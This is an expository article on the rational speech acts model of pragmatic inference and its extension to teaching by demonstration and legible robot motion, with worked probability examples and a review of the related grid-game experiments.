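# The rational speech acts model applied to demonstrations and instructions

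## What is the rational speech acts model?

The rational speech acts (RSA) model is a mathematical account of how listeners infer more from a sentence than its words literally mean. In the model, a speaker chooses words by predicting how a listener will interpret them, and the listener infers from the words what such a speaker must have meant. The psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published the basic version in 2012. Linguists have since applied it to metaphor, hyperbole and vague adjectives. Researchers in robotics and machine learning have applied it to guidance, which is any demonstration, instruction, description or command meant to shape what a human or machine learner does. Someone who shows a robot the way across a garden is in effect sending it a message, and the robot can draw conclusions from the person's choice of route.

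### Grice's cooperative speaker

The model builds on an older idea from Grice (1975). In *Logic and Conversation*, he proposed that people in a conversation normally expect one another to follow a cooperative principle, which is to contribute whatever the shared purpose of the talk requires at that point. Under his maxims, speakers should say as much as the purpose needs and no more (quantity), avoid saying what they believe to be false or lack evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner). A listener who assumes that the speaker is following these maxims can draw conclusions that the words alone would not support. In one of Grice's examples, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who wants a philosophy job, and praises only the pupil's English and regular attendance. The teacher knows the pupil and knows that the reader wants more than this, so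 the reader concludes that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy.

Grice coined the word "implicature" for this kind of conclusion. He used it fairly broadly, but the cases that matter for guidance are those in which a message conveys something beyond its literal content because of what the sender could have said or done instead. The stock example is "Alex ate some of the cookies", which is literally true even if Alex ate them all, though most listeners take it to mean that some are left. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, sets out the reasoning that linguists usually ascribe to the listener. The speaker said "some" where "all" would have been relevant and more informative. A speaker who knew that "all" was true would have said so. This speaker knows how many cookies Alex ate, so Alex did not eat them all.

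Each step can fail. For example, if the speaker saw only half the plate, the listener can infer little about the other half from "some". The speaker can also take the implicature back without contradiction ("some of the cookies; in fact, all of them"), which distinguishes it from the literal meaning.

Grice thought all of this applied beyond language. He described talking as one variety of purposive behaviour, and wanted his scheme to cover influencing and directing what other people do as well as informing them. In his example, someone who is mending a car and needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. The later extension from sentences to demonstrations is therefore close to his original programme.

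### The three equations

What Grice offered was an argument in prose, and it yields no numbers. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, complain that informal theories of this kind predict only the direction of an effect, while the data from experiments come in degrees. RSA replaces the maxims with three formulas. In the form that Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, give them, with the notation slightly simplified, they are:

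$$\text{Literal listener:}\quad P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto [\![u]\!](s)\cdot P(s)$$

$$\text{Speaker:}\quad P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\, U(u;s)\big), \qquad U(u;s) = \log P_{L_0}(s \mid u) - C(u)$$

$$\text{Pragmatic listener:}\quad P_{L_1}(s \mid u) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid s)\cdot P(s)$$

Here s is a possible state of the world (how many cookies Alex ate) and u is an utterance. The prior, P(s), is how probable the state seemed before anyone spoke. The double brackets stand for literal meaning, and their value is 1 if u is true in s and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each option by the total over all options gives probabilities that add up to 1.

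The literal listener, L0, rules out the states in which the sentence is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. The model doesn't require such listeners to exist. Degen notes that modellers generally treat L0 as a dummy component that ties the calculation to conventional meaning. L0 also gives the recursion a starting point, without which the speaker and listener would reason about each other's reasoning forever.

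The speaker, S1, knows the true state and wants L0 to infer it. The utility, U, measures how good an utterance is for this purpose. The first term of U is zero when the utterance would make L0 certain of the true state, and it drops as L0 becomes less sure of that state. It is minus infinity for a false utterance, so a speaker who has anything true to say never says something false. C(u) is the cost of the utterance, such as its length or the effort of finding the word.

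The rationality parameter, α (alpha), sets how reliably the speaker picks the option with the highest utility. At α = 0, the speaker ignores utility and chooses at random. At α = 1, with no costs, the speaker picks each utterance in proportion to the chance that it leads L0 to the right answer. As α grows without limit, the chance that the speaker picks the best option approaches 1.

A little algebra shows where the maxims went. The speaker's formula is the same as

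$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto \big(P_{L_0}(s \mid u)\cdot e^{-C(u)}\big)^{\alpha}$$

and if all states are equally probable beforehand, L0's probability for a state is just the truth value of the sentence divided by the number of states in which it is true. The speaker therefore favours sentences that are true, that fit few states, and that are cheap. Scontras and colleagues match these preferences to Quality, Quantity and Manner. Relevance has no separate term in the basic model, though modellers can add it by letting the utility count only information on the topic under discussion.

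The pragmatic listener, L1, then applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence. For each state, L1 multiplies the state's initial probability by the probability that a speaker in that state would choose those words.

### "Some" and "all" in numbers

*Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference* (Bergen, Levy and Goodman, 2015) works through the smallest case that produces an implicature. In the two possible states, Alex ate either all the cookies or some but not all of them ("not all" for short). The two possible utterances are "some" and "all". The states are equally likely, both utterances have zero cost, and α = 1.

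When L0 hears "some", it gives each of the two states a probability of 1/2, because the word is true in both. If it heard "all" instead, it would give a probability of 1 to the only state where that word is true.

A speaker who knows that Alex ate all the cookies weights each word by the probability that L0 would assign to the truth after hearing it. That probability is 1 for "all" and 1/2 for "some", so the speaker says "all" with probability 2/3 and "some" with probability 1/3. A speaker who knows that a few cookies are left says "some" with probability 1, because "all" would be false.

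When L1 hears "some", it weights each state by its prior probability times the probability that the speaker would say "some" in that state. The weights are 1/2 × 1/3 for "all" and 1/2 × 1 for "not all", a ratio of one to three. L1 therefore gives "not all" a probability of 3/4, where L0 gave it 1/2. This shift is the implicature, and it is a matter of degree, whereas in Grice's scheme the implicature is either there or not.

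The strength of the inference depends on α. With the other settings unchanged, L1 assigns "not all" a probability of (1 + 2^α) / (2 + 2^α). At α = 4 this is about 0.94, because the speaker would rarely say "some" when "all" was true. Even at α = 0, when the speaker picks at random among the true sentences, the probability is 2/3. This speaker makes no attempt to be informative, but "some" is still evidence for "not all" because it is the only true sentence in that state and one of two true sentences in the "all" state.

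L1's interpretation also depends on its prior beliefs. Suppose that Alex is known for finishing the plate, and L1 starts with a 90 per cent probability that the cookies are all gone. Hearing "some" from the α = 1 speaker above lowers this only to 75 per cent, so L1 still treats the implicature that some cookies are left as probably false. Degen reports preliminary evidence that priors affect how people interpret "some" less than the model implies.

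The result also depends on how the modeller divides up the states. Degen's version has four cookies and counts each number eaten as a separate state. "Some" is then true in four states, which makes it a much poorer way to convey "all". A speaker who means "all" says "some" only one time in five, and L1 ends up about 94 per cent confident that cookies remain.

The model's prediction also depends on the list of things the speaker could have said. If the phrase "some but not all" is added to the options at no extra cost, a speaker who knows that cookies are left says plain "some" only a third of the time. A speaker who knows that none are left says it just as often, so the implicature disappears. Linguists call this the symmetry problem. Bergen and colleagues address it with the cost term, arguing that the longer phrase takes more effort. If the phrase costs 1 unit, L1's probability for "not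 all" recovers to about 0.63, and it rises towards 3/4 as the cost increases. This solution works, but it makes the prediction depend on the modeller's choice of costs as well as alternatives. The same will hold for demonstrations, where the alternatives are all the other things the demonstrator might have done.

The alternatives need not form a scale like "some" and "all". In Frank and Goodman's original example, a speaker may use one word to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. On hearing "blue", L1 favours the blue square, with probability 0.6, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle". "Circle" is more specific than "blue" only in this context, where one object is a circle and two are blue.

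Frank and Goodman tested the model on games like this one. They asked people online to divide 100 dollars in bets among the objects a speaker might mean, and the average bets closely matched the model's predictions once it included people's measured prior expectations. A later study by Goodman and Stuhlmüller used the sentence "some of the letters had checks inside" and varied whether the speaker had looked into all the letters. People's interpretations changed with the speaker's knowledge, as the model predicted. The evidence from such games is open to dispute. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* recounts that people who play them without prior practice show no very robust tendency to make the more sophisticated inferences.

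In the basic model, a listener can never conclude that a sentence is literally false. L0 gives a probability of zero to any state in which the sentence is false, so S1 never uses the sentence there, and L1 also gives that state a probability of zero. *(RSA)²* (2025) includes a general proof of this. A listener who hears that a kettle cost a thousand dollars therefore cannot conclude that it was merely expensive. Extended versions avoid this limit by letting the listener infer both the facts and what the speaker is talking about (the price, or how annoying the price was).

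### From words to actions

To apply the model to guidance, we let the hidden state s be what the person wants. This is usually represented by a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions by how much the person wants them. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of picking mushrooms. Each colour or pattern has a weight, positive if it tends to go with good eating and negative if it does not, and the reward for picking a mushroom is the sum of the weights of its features. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) does the same for flights, with eight weights for things like carrier and price. In a grid world studied in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019), reaching the goal earns 10 points, and each of three colours of tile is either safe (0 points) or dangerous (minus 2). This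 gives eight possible reward functions, and the learner has to find out which is the true one.

A learner also needs a model of how people act on what they want. People mostly do what serves them, but not always, and the standard model of this is noisy-rational choice, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(α × reward). This is the speaker's formula with reward in place of informativeness. If two routes are alike except that one crosses a dangerous tile and so scores 2 points less, then at α = 1 the person is about 7.4 times as likely to take the route that avoids the tile. Allowing for mistakes matters because a learner that assumed perfect choices would have to rule out the true reward function permanently the first time the person made one.

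Planning means choosing actions to achieve goals, and a learner who watches someone act can do the reverse, inferring the person's goals from their actions. Psychologists call this inverse planning. In machine learning it is usually called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward function and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. In the Bayesian version, the learner scores each candidate reward function by multiplying its prior probability by the probability that a person with that reward function would have acted as observed. Milli and Dragan give the example of a robot that knows it may use the pavement and wants to know whether it may also walk on the grass. A person who is just trying to get somewhere is equally likely to take either surface if grass is allowed, and will keep to the pavement if it is not. The robot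 sees the person on the pavement. If it initially considered both possibilities equally likely, and we ignore mistakes by the walker, it should now assign a probability of 2/3 to grass being forbidden. It cannot be more certain after one walk, because the behaviour fits both reward functions. Sumers and colleagues describe this as a basic difficulty of the method, since people can take the same action for many different reasons.

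### Numbering the levels

The person who walks to the goal without thinking about being watched is a literal demonstrator, S0. The robot that takes the walk at face value is a literal learner, L0. A communicative (sometimes called "pedagogic") demonstrator or speaker, S1, chooses actions or words for what L0 will infer from them. A pragmatic learner or listener, L1, assumes that the sender is an S1 and infers what such a sender must have meant. The number in each label is the agent's level, which goes up by one when a sender reasons about a listener and stays the same when a listener reasons about a sender: S1 reasons about L0, and L1 reasons about S1. L1 therefore takes two steps of reasoning, one to S1 and one from S1 to L0, although its level is only 1. The mathematics also allows higher levels, such as an S2 that reasons about L1. With words, the chain starts from L0, who has a dictionary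 to go by. Actions have no dictionary, so the chain starts from S0, and L0 already has to reason about why somebody did something.

The usual labels in work on language are L0, S1 and L1, and *Assertion and Belief* (2026) still uses them. Other papers number the same agents differently.

| Agent | Label | Milli and Dragan | Lin and colleagues | Franke and Degen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal demonstrator or speaker | S0 | H0 | none | S0 |
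| Literal learner or listener | L0 | R0 | base listener | R0 |
| Communicative demonstrator or speaker | S1 | H1 | S1 | S1 |
| Pragmatic learner or listener | L1 | R1 | L2 | R2 |

In Milli and Dragan's notation, H is the human and R is the robot. In *Reasoning in Reference Games*, Franke and Degen (2016) use R for the receiver. They add one to the level at every step, so the Gricean listener, who reasons about a level-1 speaker, is at level 2. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) also counts this way, pairing listeners L0 and L2 with speakers S1 and S3.

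"Level-1 listener", or "L1", is the label most likely to mislead, because it doesn't always refer to the same agent. Franke and Degen's level-1 listener, which *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task* calls "L1", reasons about a literal speaker who picks at random among true sentences. On hearing "some" in the cookie example, this listener would give "not all" a probability of 2/3, while the L1 in the table gives it 3/4.

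The symbol for the rationality parameter also varies. Bergen and colleagues and Franke and Degen write λ, while Sumers and colleagues and Lin and colleagues write β. Milli and Dragan instead use a temperature, which has the opposite effect, so a higher value makes the choice noisier. Lin and colleagues use α for the weight a speaker puts on getting the present choice right relative to describing what they want in general.

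## How can a demonstration mean more than what it achieves?

People communicate through actions even when no convention gives those actions a meaning, such as walking on the pavement to show that others should keep off the grass. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an adult teaching a child to tie her shoes. The adult slows down, exaggerates some movements, pauses, and repeats the important steps. These changes don't improve the bow, but the adult makes them because the child is watching and can use them to tell the essential steps from the incidental ones.

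Ho and colleagues propose that the ordinary reading of an action, as an attempt to reach some goal, has the same role in demonstrations that literal meaning has in language. Children recognise intentional behaviour from a young age, so a demonstrator can count on a learner to read actions this way without any prior agreement. The demonstrator can then choose actions based on what the learner will conclude from them.

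The proposal relies on a distinction between instrumental goals, which are about the state of the world, such as having a cup of coffee, and belief-directed goals, which are about what an observer comes to believe. Shafto, Goodman and Frank, in *Learning from others*, illustrate the difference with a search for the best coffee in Paris. You see a tourist buy a cup in one café, a neighbour buy one in a second, and another neighbour buy one in a third, notice you, and nod at the coffee. All three have done much the same thing. The tourist probably chose at random, so you learn almost nothing. The first neighbour may know that the coffee is good or may just have been in a hurry. The nod is better evidence because the second neighbour wants you to draw a conclusion from it.

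An adult who ties a child's shoe as a lesson has both kinds of goal, since they want to get the shoe tied and teach the child how to do it.

### Four equations

Ho and colleagues build their model in four steps, alternating between the demonstrator and the observer, who is the learner. The starting point is instrumental planning, which is all that a literal demonstrator (S0) does:

$$P(D \mid W, G_I) = \sum_{\pi_I} P(D \mid \pi_I, W)\; P(\pi_I \mid W, G_I)$$

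D is the demonstration, the whole sequence of actions and their consequences. W is the way the world works, including what each action leads to. G with the subscript I stands for the demonstrator's instrumental goals, expressed as a reward function, and π is a plan. Read from right to left, the equation describes a person with these goals settling on a plan, which then plays out in the world and produces the demonstration. It sums over plans because different plans can produce the same behaviour. *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018) sets out an earlier version for grid worlds, which uses noisy-rational choice and scores each move by the total reward the person could expect from then on.

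The literal observer (L0) runs the planning equation backwards:

$$b'(W, G_I \mid D) \propto P(D \mid W, G_I)\; b(W, G_I)$$

Here b is the observer's belief before the demonstration and b′ the belief after it. This is inverse planning, extended so that the observer can be unsure about the world as well as the person's goals. In the 2018 version, the observer updates after every move, multiplying the old belief in each possible world by the probability that the demonstrator would have chosen that action in that world and by the probability that the action would have had the result it did. The observer therefore learns from both the action and its result. For example, a child who sees a key jam learns something about the lock, whatever the adult was trying to do.

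A communicative demonstrator (S1) plans with this observer in mind:

$$P(D \mid W, O_L, G_I, G_B) = \sum_{\pi_B} P(D \mid \pi_B, W, O_L)\; P(\pi_B \mid W, O_L, G_I, G_B)$$

The form is the same as for instrumental planning, with two additions: O is the literal observer, and G with the subscript B stands for the belief-directed goals. Every possible move now has two consequences for the demonstrator to consider, a change in the world and a change in what the observer believes. The 2018 version has a simple rule for combining them:

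$$R_{\text{show}} = R_{\text{task}} + \kappa\,\big(b'(\text{truth}) - b(\text{truth})\big)$$

Each step earns its usual task reward plus a bonus for any increase in the observer's belief in the truth. The weight κ (kappa) sets how much the demonstrator cares about teaching, and the bonus disappears when κ is zero. This rule can explain why someone would step on a safe tile, step off and step on again. The repetition brings them no nearer to the goal, but it makes the observer more confident that the tile is safe. Once the observer is nearly certain, repeating the step earns little extra bonus, and the demonstrator does better to finish the task.

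Finally, the pragmatic observer (L1) applies Bayes' rule to the communicative demonstrator:

$$b'(W, G_I, G_B \mid D, O_L) \propto P(D \mid W, O_L, G_I, G_B)\; b(W, G_I, G_B)$$

The observer, L1, considers which combinations of world, practical goals and teaching goals would have led the demonstrator to act this way. A child watching an adult tie shoelaces, for example, would assume that the adult exaggerated a loop because of what the child would infer from it.

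An observer may also be unsure whether a person is trying to communicate. Ho and colleagues model this with an uncertain pragmatic observer, who starts with some probability that the person is communicating and revises it along with their other beliefs. Demonstrators can help by catching the learner's eye or saying "watch this" before they begin. In principle, the model can treat such a cue as part of the demonstrator's plan, since a demonstrator who reasons about an uncertain observer has good reason to signal that a demonstration is coming.

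This account describes the problem demonstrators and observers face and what a rational solution would look like. Ho and colleagues don't claim that people do these calculations in their heads. The calculation is demanding even for a small grid because beliefs vary continuously, so they had to approximate it with a limited set of possible beliefs.

### The grass example with a pragmatic learner

In Milli and Dragan's example, the literal robot L0 started with even odds, saw a person on the pavement, and assigned a probability of 2/3 to grass being forbidden. Suppose the walker knows the robot is watching and wants it to learn the rule. If grass is allowed, walking on it would make L0 certain of that, because nobody in this example walks on forbidden grass. Taking the pavement would leave L0 assigning a probability of only 1/3 to the truth. A walker who picks paths in proportion to these probabilities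 takes the grass three times out of four and the pavement once. If grass is forbidden, the walker always takes the pavement.

L1 sees the person on the pavement. The person was certain to walk there if grass is forbidden and had a 1/4 probability of doing so if it is allowed, so L1 gives "forbidden" a probability of 4/5. The rise from 2/3 to 4/5 is the implicature of the walk. It arises because the person could have sent a clearer message by crossing the grass if it were allowed. In the version that Milli and Dragan illustrate, the walker always crosses the grass when it is allowed, so seeing the person on the pavement makes L1 certain that grass is forbidden.

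| What the learner assumes about the walker | Chance of pavement if grass is allowed | Learner's probability that grass is forbidden, after seeing pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Communicative, picks paths in proportion to L0's belief | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| Communicative, always picks the clearest path | 0 | 1 |
| Equally likely to be literal or communicative (in proportion) | 3/8 | 8/11 |

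The two communicative walkers differ only in the rationality parameter, α. If the walker's choice probabilities are proportional to L0's belief raised to the power α, L1's probability for "forbidden" is (1 + 3^α) / (2 + 3^α). At α = 0 the walker ignores the robot and the probability is 2/3, the same as L0's. At α = 2 it is about 0.91, and it approaches 1 as α grows. The formula for "some" in the cookie example is the same, with 2 in place of 3. Like "some", the pavement fits both possibilities but favours one because a better signal for the other was available.

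Milli and Dragan think it is unrealistic to expect people to signal perfectly, so the probability of 1 is best read as a limit. The robot's confidence that grass is forbidden should fall between 2/3 and 1, depending on how reliably this walker signals. A robot that mistakes a literal walker for a communicative one will be too confident that grass is forbidden.

The last row of the table shows an observer who is unsure whether the walker is communicating. Starting from even odds, this observer ends with 8/11, or about 0.73, which is between the literal and pragmatic answers. An especially informative act is also some evidence that the person meant to inform. Seeing the walker cross the grass raises the probability that they are communicating from 1/2 to 3/5, because communicative walkers take the grass more often than literal ones do. Seeing them on the pavement lowers it to 5/11.

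### Odd actions and deliberate evidence

Ho and colleagues name two ways in which pragmatic observers differ from literal ones. In "deviation attribution", the observer explains an otherwise odd action by an intention to inform. In "inferential amplification", the observer gives evidence more weight when they think someone has presented it on purpose.

A rational speech acts analysis of an experiment by Butler and Markman on preschool children distinguishes a literal observer from a pragmatic one. An adult who is tidying up puts an unfamiliar wooden block down on some paperclips, which stick to it. A literal observer takes the adult's goal to be putting things away and treats placing the block on the clips as noise. Still, the sticking is modest evidence that blocks of this kind are magnetic. Now suppose the adult first says "Look, watch this". A pragmatic observer can infer that the adult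 put the block on the clips to show something. The sticking also becomes stronger evidence, because an adult who wanted the child to believe that the blocks are magnetic, and was being honest about it, would do this only if they were.

The model also implies that a silent but deliberate placement should teach the child about as little as an accidental drop, because neither is related to tidying or intended for the child's benefit. Four-year-olds in the experiment behaved roughly this way, although Ho and colleagues fitted the model after the results were known.

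A communicative cue adds little when a demonstration has no visible result. In another study, infants watch an adult briefly place an upturned flower pot over an unpeeled banana. If the banana comes out peeled, a pragmatic observer becomes much more confident than a literal one that the pot is some kind of peeler. If the banana comes out unchanged, the pragmatic observer's expectations about the pot barely change, however warmly the adult addressed the infant.

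Amplification also depends on the demonstrator being knowledgeable and well-meaning. Shafto and colleagues point out that their framework can also represent an actor who wants to deceive, in which case a learner should draw very different conclusions from the same behaviour. A learner should also infer little from a demonstrator who is confident but has poor judgement.

### How actions differ from words

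A modeller of language has to decide what else the speaker might have said, whereas the alternatives to an action are often supplied by the situation and visible to an observer. Ho and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Király, Csibra and Gergely, in which an adult turns on a light by touching it with their head, either with their hands free or while clutching a blanket. An adult with free hands could have used them, so using the head suggests that the head is important. If the adult's hands are full, they had no other way to turn on the light, so a pragmatic observer becomes surer that the light is worth turning on but has no reason to copy the method, and will probably use a hand. In the model, making the demonstration communicative therefore increases imitation of the head action when the adult's hands are free and reduces it when they are full.

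Shafto and colleagues calculate the probabilities in a similar case. Bob presses both buttons on a box at once and a light comes on. The cause might be button A, button B or the two together, each equally likely beforehand. A learner who ignores Bob's reasons still gives each possibility a probability of 1/3. If Bob knows how the box works and only wants the light on, the probability that both buttons are necessary rises to 1/2, because he could have pressed just one if one were enough. If he is teaching, that probability rises to about 2/3 after one round of reasoning about the learner, because pressing both buttons would be a confusing way to show what one of them does.

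Leaving an action out can be informative for the same reason. In another of their examples, Tim pulls a knob on a complicated toy, it squeaks, and he stops. The toy has one function or two. If Tim just likes squeaking, he would have stopped there in either case, so the two possibilities remain equally likely. If he is teaching, he would probably have shown a second function if there were one, so the probability that the toy has only one function rises to about 0.69 by the same one-round calculation.

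Modellers still have to choose which alternatives to include. The grass example allows only two paths. If the walker could also point at the grass and shake their head with no extra effort, someone who knew that grass was forbidden would often do that, so silently keeping to the pavement would be weaker evidence of a ban. This is the symmetry problem from the cookie example.

The cost of an utterance is usually a little effort, whereas a demonstration can use up time, money or safety, and these losses are measured in the same units as the task's rewards. Suppose that the grass is wet and that a walker loses 1 point by crossing it. At α = 1, a literal walker who is allowed on the grass now crosses it only about 27 per cent of the time. Seeing the walker take the pavement is therefore weaker evidence that grass is forbidden, and L0 gives "forbidden" a probability of 0.58, compared with 0.67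 when the grass is dry. If a walker wants the robot to learn that grass is allowed, crossing it would raise L0's belief in the truth to 1, while staying on the pavement would leave it at 0.42. The difference is 0.58, so crossing is worthwhile only if κ, the weight the walker puts on teaching, is above about 1.7 points. Below that, the walker will stay on the pavement and leave the robot believing that grass is probably forbidden.

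The wet grass also shows that a demonstration can have two purposes. Saying "some" achieves very little apart from its effect on the listener, but a walker who crosses the lawn to show that it is allowed also gets to the other side. Ho and colleagues give an example of a purely communicative act, in which a cyclist riding beside a friend lifts both hands from the handlebars. The gesture doesn't help her travel, and her friend has to know what hands on handlebars are normally for to understand that she is showing she can balance without them.

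Showing differs from doing only when the learner will need the lesson for more than the current task. If a learner just needs to repeat one route across one garden, the best demonstration is to walk that route. A detour over the grass becomes useful when the learner will later have to cross a different garden alone and needs to know the rule about grass. Ho and colleagues build this condition into their experiments, where the demonstrator has to convey which tile colours are safe, and the same colours will appear again in new layouts.

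### Teaching by example and legible motion

The combination of planning and pragmatics has roots in Bayesian models of teaching by example, often called Bayesian pedagogy. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, consider a teacher who knows a concept, h, and chooses data, d, to help a learner infer it:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}, \qquad P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\, P(h)$$

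These are the rational speech acts formulas for S1 and L1 with examples in place of utterances and no cost term. The main difference is that the teacher and the learner each reason about the other as fully rational, so the chain has no fixed number of levels. The solution is a pair of strategies that no longer changes when either party takes the other's into account. There can be several such pairs, and Shafto and colleagues select one by starting from the examples that would turn up if nobody were teaching and repeating the two steps until the probabilities stop changing. In the grass example with α = 1, starting from the literal walker, this would raise the robot's probability from 2/3 to 4/5, then 6/7, then 8/9, approaching 1. Shafto and colleagues add that people might reach the same answer without explicit recursion.

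They tested the model with the rectangle game. The teacher sees a rectangle on a board and marks points, which the computer labels as inside or outside, to help a learner guess where the rectangle is. If the teacher marks two points inside, the model predicts that they will be at opposite corners. A learner who expects corners will draw the tightest rectangle around the points, and a teacher who expects the learner to do this will choose corners. Eighteen students played the teacher without meeting a learner. After an adjustment for area, 87 per cent of their inside points were in the corner regions, and 97 per cent of their outside points were close to the rectangle's edge. Other students, who never met a teacher but were told that one had picked the points, tended to draw rectangles with the inside points at the corners.

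A dot on a board has no use apart from teaching, however, so the rectangle game involves only belief-directed goals. It also starts from random sampling, which poorly describes how people behave when they are doing a task. The teaching calculation for Bob's box has the same limitation, because the 2/3 comes from a teacher who imagines a learner treating button presses as random. If the imagined learner instead reads the presses as attempts to turn on the light, as Ho and colleagues' literal observer would, the same two steps give 5/7, or about 0.71. The difference is small here, but the new starting point allows the model to cover demonstrations in which the person is also trying to get something done. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) introduced a Bayesian model of this kind of teaching and reported that even standard inverse reinforcement learning programs learned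 better from people who were trying to teach.

Roboticists had meanwhile reached a similar idea, with the robot as the demonstrator and a person as the observer. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two easily confused properties. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it from the motion. Both definitions assume that people expect robots to move efficiently, but they rely on opposite inferences, from goal to motion for predictability and from motion to goal for legibility.

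Moving predictably can conflict with making the goal clear. When a robot arm reaches for the right-hand one of two objects, the direct path is the predictable one, but its first part may look much like a reach for the left-hand object. An arm that swings out to the right takes a longer path but makes its target clear sooner. In the terms of the rational speech acts model, this second arm is an S1 that plans for a human L0.

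Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, wrote an algorithm that exaggerates motion in this way but limits how far it can stray from what an observer would expect. In their studies with novice users, legibility increased within the limit. Beyond it, people found the motion confusing and became less confident that they knew what the robot was doing. An observer who considered only the two objects would not become confused, because a wider swing to the right still fits the right-hand object better than the left. Human observers can also consider other explanations, such as that the arm is reaching for something else or has malfunctioned.

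## Do people give and read demonstrations this way?

People change how they act when they want to teach, largely in the ways the model predicts. There is weaker evidence that learners learn more from a demonstration when they know it is meant to teach. Most of the direct tests are online games on small grids, starting with two that Ho and colleagues published in 2016.

In one experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals, and the researchers told each person which goal held the reward. People in the "Do" condition earned money by reaching it. Those in the "Show" condition earned money according to how well a partner did after seeing their moves. Every route eventually reveals the goal, but some reveal it sooner. For example, one goal lay above and to the right of the start, and another lay at the lower right. Someone walking to the upper goal who goes right first seems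 for much of the walk to be heading for the lower one, while going up first immediately makes the lower goal less likely. The model therefore predicts that people in the "Show" condition will tend to go up first.

This goal and one other each came up three times. On average, Show participants took the more revealing route 1.82 times out of three, and Do participants took it 1.05 times. The model predicted no difference between the groups for the remaining goal, but Show participants zigzagged more often on the way there. Ho and colleagues suggest that participants did this to signal that they were heading directly for that goal.

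### Teaching which tiles are safe

The other game used the coloured tiles described earlier. The researchers recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and had usable data from 58, 29 in each condition. Everyone first practised with all eight possible reward functions, learning by trial and error which colours were safe and then applying this to a new layout. In the main rounds, the researchers told them which colours were safe. Show participants were also told that another person would watch their moves, without seeing their points, and then play on a different grid. The Show participants would receive that person's winnings on top of their own.

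Participants in the Do condition took short routes to the goal. Those in the Show condition made detours through several safe colours, stayed on safe coloured tiles when a white tile would have worked just as well, and went back and forth across the border between two safe colours.

Aimless wandering would also produce longer and more varied walks. To separate teaching from noise, Ho and colleagues (2020) fitted two models to each person's moves. One plans only for points, and the other adds the bonus for improving an observer's beliefs, weighted by κ. The points-only model is the larger model with the bonus switched off, so the larger model can never fit worse. The researchers therefore tested whether it fitted better by more than its three extra parameters per person would achieve by chance. For 29 people, chance alone would give a chi-squared value of about 87. The Do group's value was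 100.78, which is consistent with chance (p = .15), while the Show group's was 391.60 (p < 10⁻³⁹). Both models allowed for noisy choices, so the points-only model could have accounted for the Show walks if they had been random.

The best-fitting κ averaged 5.31 points in the Show group. At that weight, moving an observer from one chance in eight to certainty is worth about 4.6 points, a little more than the 4 points lost on two dangerous tiles. The Do group averaged 2.55, but the teaching bonus did not reliably improve the fit there, so this is weak evidence that people who were just doing the task also wanted to teach.

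In 2018, Ho and colleagues analysed each reward function separately and found that the teaching model fitted better for seven of the eight in the Show group and one of the eight in the Do group. The walks came from the same 58 people, so this is not an independent replication. The papers of 2016, 2018 and 2020 analyse the same coloured-tile experiment in three ways.

The 2018 paper added an experiment on observers. The researchers showed each of the 464 recorded walks to new participants, who judged whether each colour was safe and how confident they were. Half of these observers also read that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them the safe and dangerous colours. Two people judged each walk with this information and two without it, for a total of about 1,850 observers.

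Watching a Show walk multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 1.5, while being told that the walk was a lesson multiplied them by only 1.14. An observer who would otherwise be right 70 per cent of the time would be right about 78 per cent of the time when watching a Show walk, and about 73 per cent when told that the walk was a lesson.

On a scale of 0 to 100, Show walks raised confidence by 3.3 points and the instruction raised it by 3.6. Telling people they were watching a lesson thus raised their confidence about as much as a real lesson did, but improved their accuracy much less. The researchers found no sign that the instruction raised confidence less for Do walks, where it was false.

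### Jumping over red tiles

The tile game does not show whether people who teach expect the learner to work out their intentions, as the model assumes, or just to notice what happens. Ho and colleagues used a second game with 80 participants to distinguish these possibilities. Players crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point for each step and 10 for landing on a red tile. Green "jumper" tiles sometimes moved a player two squares instead of one. In some rounds the jumpers were strong and did this three times in four, and in others they were weak and did it one time in four. The player knew which kind they had. The 41 people in the Show condition also won or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner could tell if the jumpers were strong or weak.

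Suppose a player uses a green tile to try to jump over a red one. With strong jumpers, the expected loss from landing on red is 2.5 points, and with weak ones it is 7.5. A player who takes the risk presumably believes that the jumpers are strong, and an observer can learn this even if the jump fails. If players are, say, ten times as likely to try the jump with strong jumpers as with weak ones, an observer who starts with even odds and sees a failed attempt should put the probability that the jumpers are strong at about 0.77. An observer who considers only the outcome would put it at 0.25, because failures are three times as common with weak jumpers.

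In simulations, demonstrators teaching either kind of observer jumped more than those who were just playing, but only those teaching an observer who reads intentions took more risky jumps. The human Show participants made about 0.7 more jumps per round than the Do participants, and their jumps had about 2.7 times the odds of being risky. This is probably the best evidence in the series for the model's account of teachers, because risky jumps lose points and make little sense as lessons for someone who only counts how often jumps succeed.

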